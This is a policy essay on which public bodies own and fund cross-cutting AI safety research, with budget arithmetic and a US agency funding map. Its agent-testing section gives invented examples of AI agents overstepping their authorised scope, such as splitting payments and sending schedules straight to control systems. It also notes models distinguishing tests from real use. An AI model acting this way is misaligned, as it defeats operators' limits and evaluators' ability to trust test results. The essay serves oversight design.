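# Who owns cross-cutting AI safety research, and who pays for it

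## What it means for a public body to own a line of safety research

AI safety research studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, how to test whether they do, and how to limit harm when they do not. AI companies, universities, charities and government laboratories all do some of it. Some of the risks it deals with belong to one part of government, but many are cross-cutting, meaning that they concern several public bodies and fall wholly within the remit of none. For example, an AI system that moves money without permission is a problem for a bank supervisor, and the same fault in a system that runs a power station is a problem for an energy regulator, but neither body is responsible for finding out how to detect the fault in general.

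A public body owns a line of safety research when it has a written duty to do the research, a budget line that pays for it, the staff and access needed to do the work, and someone accountable for the result. Public bodies often have only one or two of these, and outsiders who see one can easily assume the body has all four.

Vague terms cause practical problems in government, and "AI safety" is vaguer than "research and development", which has already caused some. The US Department of Energy has 16 sites that clean up nuclear waste, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, found that they had no common definition of "research and development". The sites interpreted the phrase differently and sent the department inconsistent information, according to GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023).

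### The main kinds of safety research

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. Alignment research aims to make systems use their capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Whose intentions these should be is an open question, since the developer's, the user's and the public's can differ. Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a model, including why it produced a particular output. The science of testing involves developing evaluations, which are systematic assessments of a system before or after release, and studying how much their results reveal about real use. Research on resilience to misuse covers both safeguards in the AI system that hold up when somebody tries to make it act harmfully and measures outside it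 that help hospitals, banks or power networks absorb an attack and recover.

People define the scope of AI safety research differently. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, has a separate heading for protecting hardware and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Under a narrow definition, that work is computer security, not AI safety. Anyone drafting a duty to do "AI safety research" therefore has to state whether it includes such work.

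Alignment and interpretability research can serve every sector because it studies the model itself, and a bank's payments desk and a hospital's records office can use the same general-purpose model. Resilience work is more often specific to one sector. A better fraud check, for example, helps banks but does little for a vaccine maker. A central body can still pay for this kind of work. Bengio and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, totaling up to £4 million, for projects to safeguard societal systems.

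Testing raises both sector-specific and cross-cutting questions. Whether a model gives safe advice on the dose of a particular drug is a question for the medicines regulator. But every tester needs to know how many trials are enough and whether the model can tell a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues say models now make this distinction more often.

### An example: does an agent stay within its scope?

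An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and acts on its surroundings to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. It may create files, act on the web or hand parts of a job to other agents. Whoever deploys an agent authorises its scope, which covers the data it may read, the accounts it may use and the actions it may take without asking. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that rogue agents breached companies in the summer of 2026.

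Many public bodies would benefit from a general method for testing whether an agent stays within its authorised scope. The tester might first write down the scope precisely enough to check any single action against it, then give the agent a task in a realistic copy of its working environment, where some ways of completing the task would breach the scope. Software would record every step the agent takes. The tester would compare each step with the scope, count the runs that contain a breach, and repeat the test with other tasks.

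Recording every step an agent takes can reveal mistakes that the final result hides. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how agents are evaluated, gave the Associated Press an example in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). He said earlier methods for testing an agent that books flights checked only whether it had booked the right flight, so an agent could pass despite making a huge mistake along the way. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) makes a similar point about programming agents, which may reach a correct result by a fragile or poorly grounded route. It adds that a wrong result may still reveal where the process broke down.

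The agents in the table are invented but fairly ordinary. Each could finish its task correctly and still go outside its scope.

| Public body | What the agent does | Authorised scope | A breach the test should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervisor | Pays a firm's suppliers | Payments of up to £10,000 | Splits a £15,000 payment in two |
| Medicines regulator | Sorts side-effect reports in a drug trial | Read and label the reports | Opens the file that shows which patients received the drug |
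| Energy regulator | Plans output for a power network | Propose a schedule to an engineer | Sends the schedule straight to the control system |
| Cyber agency | Looks for weaknesses in a company's network | The company's own servers | Follows a connection into a supplier's server |

The scope differs from row to row, and each body is best placed to write its own. The rest of the method, including the statistics, is the same for all of them. Suppose an agent completes 300 runs without a breach. If *p* is the true chance of a breach in any one run, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^300, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 1%. So 300 clean runs cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a breach in about one run in a hundred. If each run stands for one payment, an agent that makes 10,000 payments a day could be making about 100 of them out of scope. Even this estimate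 assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on loss of human control over AI, described how hard it is to make results informative outside the test setting.

No standard version of the method exists. Kapoor told AP in November 2026 that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even in cases as simple as booking a flight. He is one researcher, with a new paper on the subject. Bengio and colleagues also call methods for measuring the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI nascent, but Kapoor belonged to their writing group, so the two sources are not fully independent. Anka Reuel, who works on evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers had not yet learned to evaluate even the simplest form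 of AI effectively, and that sources of variation increase as testing expands from a model to a whole system and then to several agents together. The closest thing to a standard is the voluntary framework that the White House completed in August 2026, but it covers hacking capability, not whether an agent keeps to what its operator allowed. The White House had also not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), which makes it hard for agencies and companies outside the arrangement to adopt it.

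### Regulators, funders, performers and coordinators

Suppose a legislator hears that four agencies are "working on" agent testing. One may be writing rules, another awarding grants and a third chairing a committee, and quite possibly nobody is building the test.

A regulator sets rules and checks that others follow them. A sector regulator does this for one field, such as medicines, finance or road vehicles. An energy regulator could require every network operator to test whether its AI agents act outside their scope, without knowing how to design a good test.

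A research funder pays other people to do research, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) is close to a pure example. It operates no laboratories itself, according to NSF's *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide*. In the 2020 financial year, it paid out 74% of its research and education money as grants, 21% as cooperative agreements and 5% as contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation*. About four-fifths of such money typically goes to colleges, universities and academic consortia. NSF could pay a university team to work out the statistics of agent testing, but it has no laboratory of its own in which to test a new agent.

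A research performer does the work with its own staff. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes its work as conducting research and developing and testing mitigations. It is also a small funder, through its seed grants.

A coordinating body brings agencies together but does not control their money. In the United States, it can be a coordinator appointed by the President, a task force, or several agencies in one building, according to GAO's page of leading practices. For AI research, much of this role falls to the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House's science office. Kraprayoon, for example, wants OSTP and NSF to set common priorities for other agencies' research to follow. Coordination can reduce duplicated effort and reveal gaps. However, GAO's *Managing for Results* lists the usual difficulties of interagency groups as defining outcomes, ensuring accountability,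 establishing leadership and using resources. A coordinator without authority over staff and budgets depends on its members for all of these.

A single public body can both regulate safety and do its own research. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses and publishes the data, and then sets national standards. AP contrasts this with how the government handles AI models. We can't infer from such cases that regulators in general do their own research.

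### The four parts of ownership

None of these roles amounts to ownership by itself. The four-part test is stricter, and it has some support in GAO's advice to agencies that work together. GAO advises them to ask whether they have identified a lead agency or individual, how they will staff and fund the work, how they will monitor progress, and whether they have documented their agreements. GAO based this advice on the academic literature, its own past reports, and interviews with nine specialists and six experienced officials. The advice therefore summarizes experience rather than a measured comparison of arrangements that worked with ones that failed.

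A mandate is the set of tasks that a body has by law or by formal instruction. A mandate for agent testing would have to name that task, because a general instruction to "promote trustworthy AI" leaves a busy agency free to do something else. The agency also has to be told about its mandate. Under an earlier US memorandum on AI regulation, OSTP and a committee had to determine which agencies were to carry out the memorandum's requirements. Some agencies told GAO that they didn't know they had been designated and so were unsure what they had to do (FedScoop, *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI*). GAO wanted OSTP to tell them, but OSTP disagreed because it had no obligation to do so.

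**A budget line.** In the United States, Congress normally sets out a duty in one law and provides the money for it in another. An authorisation is a law that creates or continues a body or programme and permits spending on it. An appropriation is a law that provides the money, usually for one year. An authorisation provides no funds by itself (Saturno, 2023, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*). The separation comes from rules that the House adopted in 1837 and the Senate in 1850, not from the Constitution.

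In a hypothetical case, Congress passes a law that directs an agency to develop a scope test for AI agents and authorises $20 million a year for it. Congress can then appropriate $20 million, $5 million or nothing. Even if the law authorises "not less than" a given sum, Congress does not have to appropriate it. If Congress provides no money, the duty remains in force because, as Saturno explains, failing to fund a duty does not by itself repeal it. But the agency may not spend money provided for other purposes on the test unless another law permits it, and without such a law its director is legally required to develop the test but has no lawful way to do so.

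Congress can also appropriate money for something it never authorised, and the enacted appropriation, in GAO's phrase, "carries its own authorization". A House member can object on the floor and have the item struck out, but once it becomes law the agency can spend the money. The agency still has no lasting duty to do the work, and when the money runs out there may be no statute showing that the work was ever its job.

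An appropriation does not guarantee a budget line, which is an amount listed separately in a budget so that anyone can see it rise or fall. For more than a century, appropriations have moved towards larger lump sums, and no rule requires them to follow the structure of the authorising laws. Saturno therefore warns that comparing what Congress authorised with what it appropriated may be difficult. An agency with a broad enough lump sum could fund agent testing one year and drop it the next without any visible cut. Kraprayoon accepts that agencies could begin safety research on a smaller scale by moving 5–10% of their existing AI research funds, but argues that a named programme with its own authorisation and appropriation would be more stable and could survive changes of staff. The memo offers no evidence for that last point, though it fits how the budget process works.

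A public body that owns a line of safety research needs staff who can build the copied environments and read the records. Those staff need access to the agents, preferably before release, and some tests also require secret information. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says that only governments can evaluate matters of national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. But capable staff with good access may not control what happens to their findings. The US government's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, was still evaluating models in June 2026 after White House officials had asked it to stop issuing public reports, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

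A public body that owns a line of safety research has a named official who must explain to a legislature or a minister whether a usable test exists and, if not, why not. A presidential coordinator for AI agents could be given that duty without money or a laboratory, and would then have to answer for work that other people were free to neglect. Responsibility can also move between departments while the work stays the same. UK AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the Prime Minister dissolved the department and, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, transferred responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office. That puts it nearer to the Prime Minister, which may help it. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports fears among critics of the wider reorganisation that handing over the old department's work could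 make accountability less clear while staff adjust to new leadership.

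## Why divided mandates leave shared research short of money

When several agencies can use the same research, each has a reason to pay for too little of it. Economists call such research a public good, meaning that one user does not use it up and that it is hard to exclude anyone once it exists. If a bank supervisor works out how many trials an agent test needs, a medicines regulator can apply the same statistics for free. But the supervisor will request funding based only on what the statistics do for banks. This alone can cause a shortfall, even if everyone involved is competent and takes the risk seriously.

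### The arithmetic with six agencies

Suppose six agencies would all benefit from research on whether AI agents stay within their scope. If total spending on the research is *G* million dollars, whoever pays, each agency gets a benefit worth 2√*G* million dollars. The formula is invented, but its shape is reasonable because each extra million adds some benefit, though less than the one before. Raising spending from $1 million to $4 million raises each agency's benefit from $2 million to $4 million, and raising that benefit to $6 million takes another $5 million of spending.

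An agency deciding alone wants the largest gap between its benefit and the cost, 2√*G* − *G*. The slope of 2√*G* is 1/√*G*, which is what the next dollar is worth to that agency. It keeps spending until the next dollar is worth exactly a dollar:

1/√*G* = 1, so *G* = 1.

The other five agencies then have no reason to contribute, because they already benefit from the research and any further dollar would return less than a dollar to the agency that paid it. Total funding stays at $1 million whether one agency pays all of it or all six split the cost.

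The six together have a combined benefit of 12√*G*, and the next dollar is worth 6/√*G* to them as a group. They would want to continue until

6/√*G* = 1, so √*G* = 6 and *G* = 36.

Spending $36 million produces a combined benefit of $72 million, or $36 million after costs. Spending $1 million produces $12 million, or $11 million after costs. Together, the agencies lose $25 million in net benefit by spending the smaller amount, even though none of them has made a mistake judged by its own costs and benefits.

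The economist Paul Samuelson published the general rule in 1954. Spending on a shared good is at the right level when the benefits of the last dollar, added up over everyone who receives them, equal its cost. If *b*ᵢ(*G*) is the benefit to agency *i*, *c*(*G*) is the cost and a prime mark means the slope, the condition for *n* agencies is

*b*₁′(*G*) + *b*₂′(*G*) + … + *b*ₙ′(*G*) = *c*′(*G*).

In the example, the left side has six terms, each equal to 1/√*G*, and the right side is 1. An agency acting alone uses only one of the six terms.

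The ratio of 36 to 1 comes from the assumed square-root curve and does not estimate how short of money AI safety research is. Other curves give very different ratios for the same six agencies.

| Value of the next dollar to one agency | One agency stops at ($ million) | The six together want ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√*G* | 1 | 36 |
| 1/*G* | 1 | 6 |
| 1/*G*² | 1 | about 2.4 |

The shortfall is smaller when returns to research diminish faster. Estimating its size therefore requires evidence about those returns, which the model cannot provide.

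Agencies also differ in how much they gain. If one of the six gets twice the benefit of the others, 4√*G*, it will spend $4 million by itself. The next dollar is worth 50 cents to each of the other five, so they pay nothing. Meanwhile, the best total for the group has risen to $49 million. A legislator who sees one agency paying for shared research therefore can't conclude that the research has enough money. In some cases, there is no shortage. If a test method costs $3 million and is worth $5 million to the bank supervisor, the supervisor will pay for it and everyone else will benefit. If the same method is worth $2 million to each of the six, no agency will pay for it alone, although it is worth $12 million in total.

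The six agencies could agree to contribute $6 million each, and each would then get a benefit worth $12 million. But an agency that dropped out would still get a benefit worth about $11 million from the other five's $30 million, without paying. All six have this incentive to drop out, so the agreement needs someone who can make them pay.

### What changes when Congress sets the budgets

A legislature sets the agencies' budgets, and in principle it could count all six benefits and provide the full $36 million. If Congress made one decision about the whole budget, the model would predict very little.

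Congress divides the decision among 12 annual appropriations bills, each drafted by a separate subcommittee. The House Appropriations Committee had approved all 12 for the 2027 financial year by late June 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *Committee Cliff Notes* (2026), a recap of House Republican committees' work. Agencies are assigned to subcommittees more by history than by subject. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, comes under the agriculture subcommittee, according to an earlier EIN Presswire recap, while the country's civilian cybersecurity agency is funded through the homeland security bill.

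Suppose the six agencies in the example fall under three subcommittees, two to each, and each subcommittee counts only the benefits to its own two. A subcommittee will stop adding money at $4 million, where 2/√*G* = 1. That is more than the $1 million in the earlier case, but still a ninth of what the six agencies would want together. The assumption is harsh, since members of Congress care about more than the agencies they fund. But a subcommittee works under a spending ceiling, so every dollar it gives to shared research comes out of something else in its own bill, while much of the benefit goes to agencies in other bills.

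Congress also passes the spending bills at different times. In early February 2026, it had completed 11 of the 12 for that financial year, but the Department of Homeland Security, including its cyber agency, had only a two-week stopgap. If several agencies had been running a joint testing programme that week, most could have committed money until September, but the cyber agency could have done so for only two weeks.

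Federal law makes it awkward for agencies to pool their money, which would be the natural remedy. An agency must spend an appropriation on its stated purposes, though it can buy things the appropriation does not mention if they contribute directly to those purposes. The medicines regulator could therefore pay to test AI agents that handle drug-trial data, but it would have more trouble justifying spending on a general method used mainly by banks and power networks.

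Congress's yearly appropriations acts also bar agencies from jointly financing boards, councils, committees and similar groups without specific approval in law. Six agencies that wanted to split the cost of a common testing council with its own staff would first need a statute. The Economy Act of 1932 offers a partial way around this by letting one agency buy services from another at cost. A bank supervisor, for example, could pay a government laboratory to test a payments agent. This works for a test that the buyer needs for its own work, but less well for the underlying method, which each agency would prefer another to pay for first.

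Even after Congress provides the money, it may not reach the research. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, Zoe Lofgren, the Democrat in line to chair the House science committee, complained that agencies were "withholding money that Congress instructed them to spend" and moving it to their own projects. She is a political opponent of the administration, but FedScoop also cites analysis by advocates suggesting that several agencies are holding back science funds. Shared research inside a lump sum would be easy to drop, because its users are spread across other agencies and may never have known how much it received.

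### The dispute over a select committee

The committees that write authorising laws have also divided AI among themselves. After the Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, some members proposed a select committee on AI, a single-subject panel outside the permanent committees. Hakeem Jeffries, who was due to become House speaker in January, had declined in October to rule one out. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that month by the news outlet Semafor that some of the Democrats due to lead committees were resisting the idea because they feared a new panel would take subjects away from them. The roundup is a second-hand account and does not name these Democrats, so it is weak evidence of their motives. A chair could also oppose a new panel because the existing committee has experienced staff and a half-written bill.

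Senators publicly disagreed about the same question. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked for a select committee to consolidate the discussion, while Chris Van Hollen of Maryland favoured a joint committee because AI "covers so many different areas". Senators who chaired committees or expected to were less enthusiastic. Ron Wyden, the incoming finance chair, wanted to see which topics the committee would cover. Bernie Sanders, who expected to chair the health and labour committee, did not immediately endorse the plan, and Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chair of the commerce committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Three senators are a small sample, but their reactions are what one would expect if they cared about jurisdiction.

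Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December, and he had not said where he stood. The question was still open three days later, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) explains that such bargaining in the House is largely informal until members adopt a rules package when the new Congress meets in January.

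Jeffries had chosen a gentler arrangement a year earlier, when he launched a Democratic commission on AI. *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, lists the senior Democrats on the science committee and the energy and commerce committee as ex officio co-chairs. This gave the existing committees a role without taking power from them, since a party commission cannot report a bill to the floor.

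A select committee would not pay for research, because the appropriations subcommittees would still write the spending bills. Some select committees can't even draft legislation. A select committee would be useful because the same members would hear about banks, medicines, power networks and cyber defence together, and could see the combined benefit of shared research, which no existing committee has much reason to add up.

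### How agencies behave when they share a subject

In the six-agency model, each agency only weighs its own benefits against costs. Scholars of bureaucracy describe other habits that worsen the shortage and some that reduce it.

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, drew on economics and political science to argue that agencies systematically underperform on secondary goals that are hard to measure and interfere with more measurable ones. His main case is the US Forest Service, which must provide timber, grazing and recreation while protecting water and wildlife, and which observers have accused of favouring timber. He also points out that the Food and Drug Administration must review new drugs quickly while ensuring they are safe. In his account, agencies inherit a sense of what their job is and recruit staff who believe in it, so they can neglect other goals even if officials are not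 lazy and industry has not captured the agency.

Shared AI safety research has both features Biber identifies. A medicines regulator can count the applications it decides on time, but it can't easily count the accidents that a better test prevented in other sectors. The research also competes directly with the regulator's main job, since an engineer who is studying agent testing is not reviewing drug applications. A later study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that agencies which must both support and restrain the same organisations are less likely to achieve their goals, partly because their staff are unsure how their work relates to the agency's priorities. According to the study, ranking the goals or separating the missions can cause other problems, including neglect of the lower-ranked goal and coordination failures.

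Unlike the public-good model, Biber's account describes a problem inside a single agency. The problem would therefore remain if Congress gave one agency sole charge of shared research but left it with a larger job to do. That agency would no longer be tempted to wait for others to pay, but it would still be tempted to spend the money on its main job.

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agency heads want autonomy, meaning a domain that no rival disputes, and that they may turn down new tasks, or even new money, to keep it. They are wary of joint ventures for the same reason. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes how the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission litigated against each other over which of them could enforce the law on market manipulation.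 The power to punish that they were fighting over brings publicity and influence, but paying for research that other agencies will use brings little of either. Wilson's account therefore suggests that agencies might resist somebody else's control of a research subject without volunteering to fund it.

Yet agencies cooperate more than we would expect if they only protected their turf. According to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, agencies start most interagency policymaking voluntarily, with no formal requirement from Congress or the president. This counts against Wilson's account as a general description of agencies. It gives less reason to expect them to fund shared research, because writing a joint policy mostly takes staff time, while a testing programme needs money every year.

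Mandates overlap almost everywhere. The average US law delegates power to nearly three executive agencies, according to one article. Fifteen federal agencies have a role in food safety and twelve deal with exports, according to a review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss new scholarship. In 2006, Jacob Gersen distinguished overlapping jurisdiction, where several agencies have authority over a matter, from underlapping jurisdiction, where the law leaves part of it to nobody. Shared AI safety research often combines the two, because many agencies are allowed to do it but none is required to. Jason Marisam argued in 2011 that agencies with the same authority duplicate each other's work less than one might fear, because they have reasons to stay out of each other's way. That restraint saves money on routine tasks, but it could also lead every agency to leave alone research that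 nobody has started.

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, distinguish true redundancy from cases where agencies handle different parts of one problem. They doubt that merging agencies would solve such problems and instead recommend better coordination through duties to consult, formal agreements between agencies and joint policymaking. In a reply, Biber (2012) argued that any design must choose between lumping decisions on different issues together and splitting them up. A merged AI agency would still have boundaries with finance and medicine, and someone would have to work across them.

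Shah (2018) warns in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that laws requiring agencies to coordinate may also blur their accountability to the president. And none of the tools that Freeman and Rossi recommend creates an appropriation. Six agencies can agree on who will do each part of a testing programme, but the programme has no budget unless a subcommittee funds it.

Divided mandates do not always leave research short of money. The Agriculture Department and the Food and Drug Administration both fund food safety research, even though many agencies are involved. Each has a long-established budget for the work and a large stake of its own, like the agency in the arithmetic that gains more than the rest. Divided mandates therefore put research most at risk when its benefits are spread thinly and no agency has an existing programme to put it in.

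### Overlap as insurance

There is a respectable argument for leaving the work divided. In 1969, the political scientist Martin Landau argued that public administrators were too quick to treat duplication as waste, pointing out that engineers build spare parts into systems that must not fail. If a team testing AI agents misses a dangerous flaw 30% of the time, two teams working independently will both miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and three teams will all miss it about 3% of the time. A single owner that chose the wrong method, or came under pressure to report good news, would have nobody to correct it.

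Several US supervisors oversee banks, and Congress tried to improve coordination among them after the 2008 financial crisis. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, argue that more overlap might have worked better, because it would have stopped banks from choosing to answer only to the weakest supervisor. An AI developer that could pick its own tester might likewise pick the weakest one. The analogy concerns oversight more than research, but the two are closely related when research produces the test that a developer has to pass.

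Landau's calculation assumes that the teams are independent and that each works as hard as it would alone. If both use the same flawed benchmark, they will miss the same flaws, and the second team will add cost and false confidence. Each team may also work less hard because the other exists. In Michael Ting's 2003 formal model, agencies choose how much effort to make, and so may leave the work to each other. He found that redundancy can help a legislature whose agencies do not share its aims, but helps less if even one agency's aims are close to the legislature's own. If each team in the example above relaxes and now misses 60% of flaws, the pair misses 36%, which is more than one diligent team would miss. Two teams do better than one diligent team only if each misses less than about 55%.

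Overlapping mandates provide redundancy only if the teams are funded. If six agencies have an interest in agent testing but no money for it, no team exists to catch another's mistakes. A government that wants two independent teams can give one body the duty and require it to fund an outside group that uses different methods, or it can give two bodies separate budget lines. Landau's case for redundancy is a good reason to worry about a monopoly on testing, but it doesn't support unfunded overlap.

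### Other explanations for low funding

If spending on shared AI safety research is low, the cause may be something other than divided mandates. Voters and politicians may not want the research. There may be too few people who can do it, or officials may doubt that the risk is serious enough to justify the money.

Lack of political demand looks like a weaker explanation than it did a few years ago. AP reports that 64% of Americans in a September 2026 AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast. According to Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But that question combined AI with data centres, which people may oppose because of electricity bills, and people who want companies to slow down don't necessarily want the government to fund research. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group recommended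 spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI, including both development and safeguards. Hickenlooper said of what followed, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything." Demand may also have come too late to affect the budget, since the House committee had finished all its 2027 bills more than four months before the election.

Lawmakers' public remarks show little doubt about the risk. At a House roundtable in April 2026, members of both parties voiced alarm, and Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be engineering its own destruction (AP, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). But their worries had little in common. One member worried about chatbots handling government data, another about pornographic fakes, and another about military systems that might refuse on moral grounds to use lethal force. Addressing each worry would send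 money to a different agency. Voicing alarm at a roundtable also does not commit members to any spending, and the budget officers who draft agencies' requests may be more sceptical than the members.

If shared research were held back by a shortage of researchers, extra money would raise salaries or sit unspent before it produced more research, and a new owner of the research would mostly hire people away from other laboratories. Divided mandates could still contribute to the shortage, because students may not train for a field in which no agency offers steady jobs.

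The explanations predict different things, and a budget official could look for them.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Divided mandates | Agencies fund AI safety work for their own sector but not work that others would share |
| Neglect of secondary goals | An agency with sole charge still neglects shared research if it has a larger job to do, while a dedicated body does not |
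| Lack of political demand | Agencies fund little AI safety work of either kind, and both kinds grow when public concern rises |
| Scarce researchers | Funded posts stay empty, money goes unspent and pay rises |
| Doubt about the risk | Spending follows officials' own estimates of the risk and jumps after a serious incident |

The most informative comparison is between what a single agency spends on AI safety research for its own sector and what it spends on research that would serve everyone. Public demand and the agency's general view of AI risk should affect both, so a large gap would point to divided mandates. The comparison is imperfect because the gap could have other causes. Sector research is also easier to measure, which is Biber's explanation, and alignment specialists may be harder to hire than specialists in drug data. The comparison is possible only if someone records the two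 kinds of spending separately.

Comparing spending before and after a government names an owner for shared research is not a very reliable way to tell whether ownership raises funding. Governments tend to create new bodies when public concern is highest, and spending might have risen then anyway. The evidence would be stronger if spending stayed up after public attention had moved elsewhere, or if similar agencies were given the responsibility at different times and spending in each rose only after it received the responsibility.

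## Mapping the United States: which agency does what

A responsibility map is a table of the public bodies that might do a piece of research. For each body, it lists its legal basis, its role (regulator, funder, performer or coordinator), the money it has for the work and what it may not do. Anyone who suspects that divided mandates have left US research short of money needs this map first, because it shows which agencies could fund the research and whether any is required to.

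### How to build the map

A useful map of agencies starts with a task narrow enough that an outsider could tell whether somebody had done it. "AI safety" is too broad, but "develop, publish and maintain a general method for testing whether an AI agent stays within its authorised scope" is narrow enough. Splitting the task into parts also helps, because the agency best placed to work out the statistics may have no access to new AI agents.

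The annual spending laws are a better basis for a list of agencies than organisation charts, because Congress gives AI instructions to agencies that few people would think to include. Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026) lists several of these instructions from the 2026 financial year. The Federal Communications Commission had 60 days to brief Congress on AI-generated robocalls, the Treasury had 270 days to report on AI in its sanctions and money-laundering work, and the Small Business Administration had to list its AI projects. Each agency had to report on AI in its own field, and none of these instructions requires research that other agencies could use. The list summarises key provisions, so it may omit smaller ones.

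On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The order exempts statutory documents and does not apply to older ones, so a full search of the record now needs both terms. The order also gave officials 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. If Congress adopted a definition with a different scope, existing duties that refer to AI might no longer cover the same systems as new ones.

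It helps to record the exact verb used for each body and the type of document it comes from, because both affect how binding the assignment is. A statute lasts until Congress repeals it, while a White House plan lasts only as long as the President wants it to. House appropriators' report on the 2027 spending bill "encourages" NSF to support research on AI's implications for society, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), but NSF could ignore this. Senate appropriators were firmer with the Treasury, directing it to brief them within 180 days on the risk that AI models could exploit unknown software flaws at banks, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). That directive calls for a briefing rather than research, and it covers a single sector.

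Comparisons of agency funding should specify whether each sum is money the agency requested, Congress appropriated, or the agency obligated, meaning committed to salaries, contracts or grants. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, shows that NIST received $51.0 million in appropriations for AI in 2025 but obligated only $38.2 million. In 2026 it received $56.0 million and planned to obligate $70.0 million, presumably using money left over from 2025. NIST's AI funding therefore grew by 10% measured by appropriations, but by 83% measured by actual 2025 and planned 2026 obligations.

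### The testing centre and the rest of NIST

CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre, is part of NIST. Most documents from 2026 use its earlier name, CAISI. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, which officials said reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

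The centre has no statute of its own, so it works under NIST's general powers. A House committee has advanced a bill to give it a statute (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 requires NIST as a whole to support standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI systems, but does not specify how much of this work the centre should do.

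The centre mainly does research and testing with its own staff, and the 2027 request would continue that. NIST asked for $16.053 million more and 34 more posts, including five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. Only about $0.8 million of the increase would go to grants and $3.0 million to research contracts. The rest would pay for staff, computing, equipment and other services.

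| Financial year | NIST's AI work ($ million) | The centre ($ million) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | 10 | Appropriated |
| 2025 | 51.0 | 10 | Appropriated |
| 2026 | 56.0, with a floor of 55 | Up to 10; NIST counts 11 | Appropriated |
| 2027 | 73.0 | 27 or 28 | Requested |

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10 million in each year from 2024 to 2026. The statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, as quoted by the budget-news service Federal Budget IQ, sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, of which "up to" $10 million is for the centre. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) describes the $10 million as "allocated" to the centre, although the statement makes that amount a maximum and does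 not guarantee it.

Both totals for 2027 come from NIST. Its formal request adds $16 million to a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. But *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials, gives the rise as "$11.0 M to $28.0 M". The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a budget hearing, suggests why they differ. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17.0 million, with $16.053 million for the centre and $0.947 million in adjustments to the existing base. The slides appear to count both amounts as the centre's, so the formal figure of $27 million is safer to quote.

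The request also includes two separate $11 million figures that could be confused. One is the centre's existing base, and the other is the share of the new money meant for rapid testing of US and foreign models. A further $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models. Funding for NIST's AI work outside the centre would stay essentially flat at about $46 million, which is its 2026 amount plus the adjustments.

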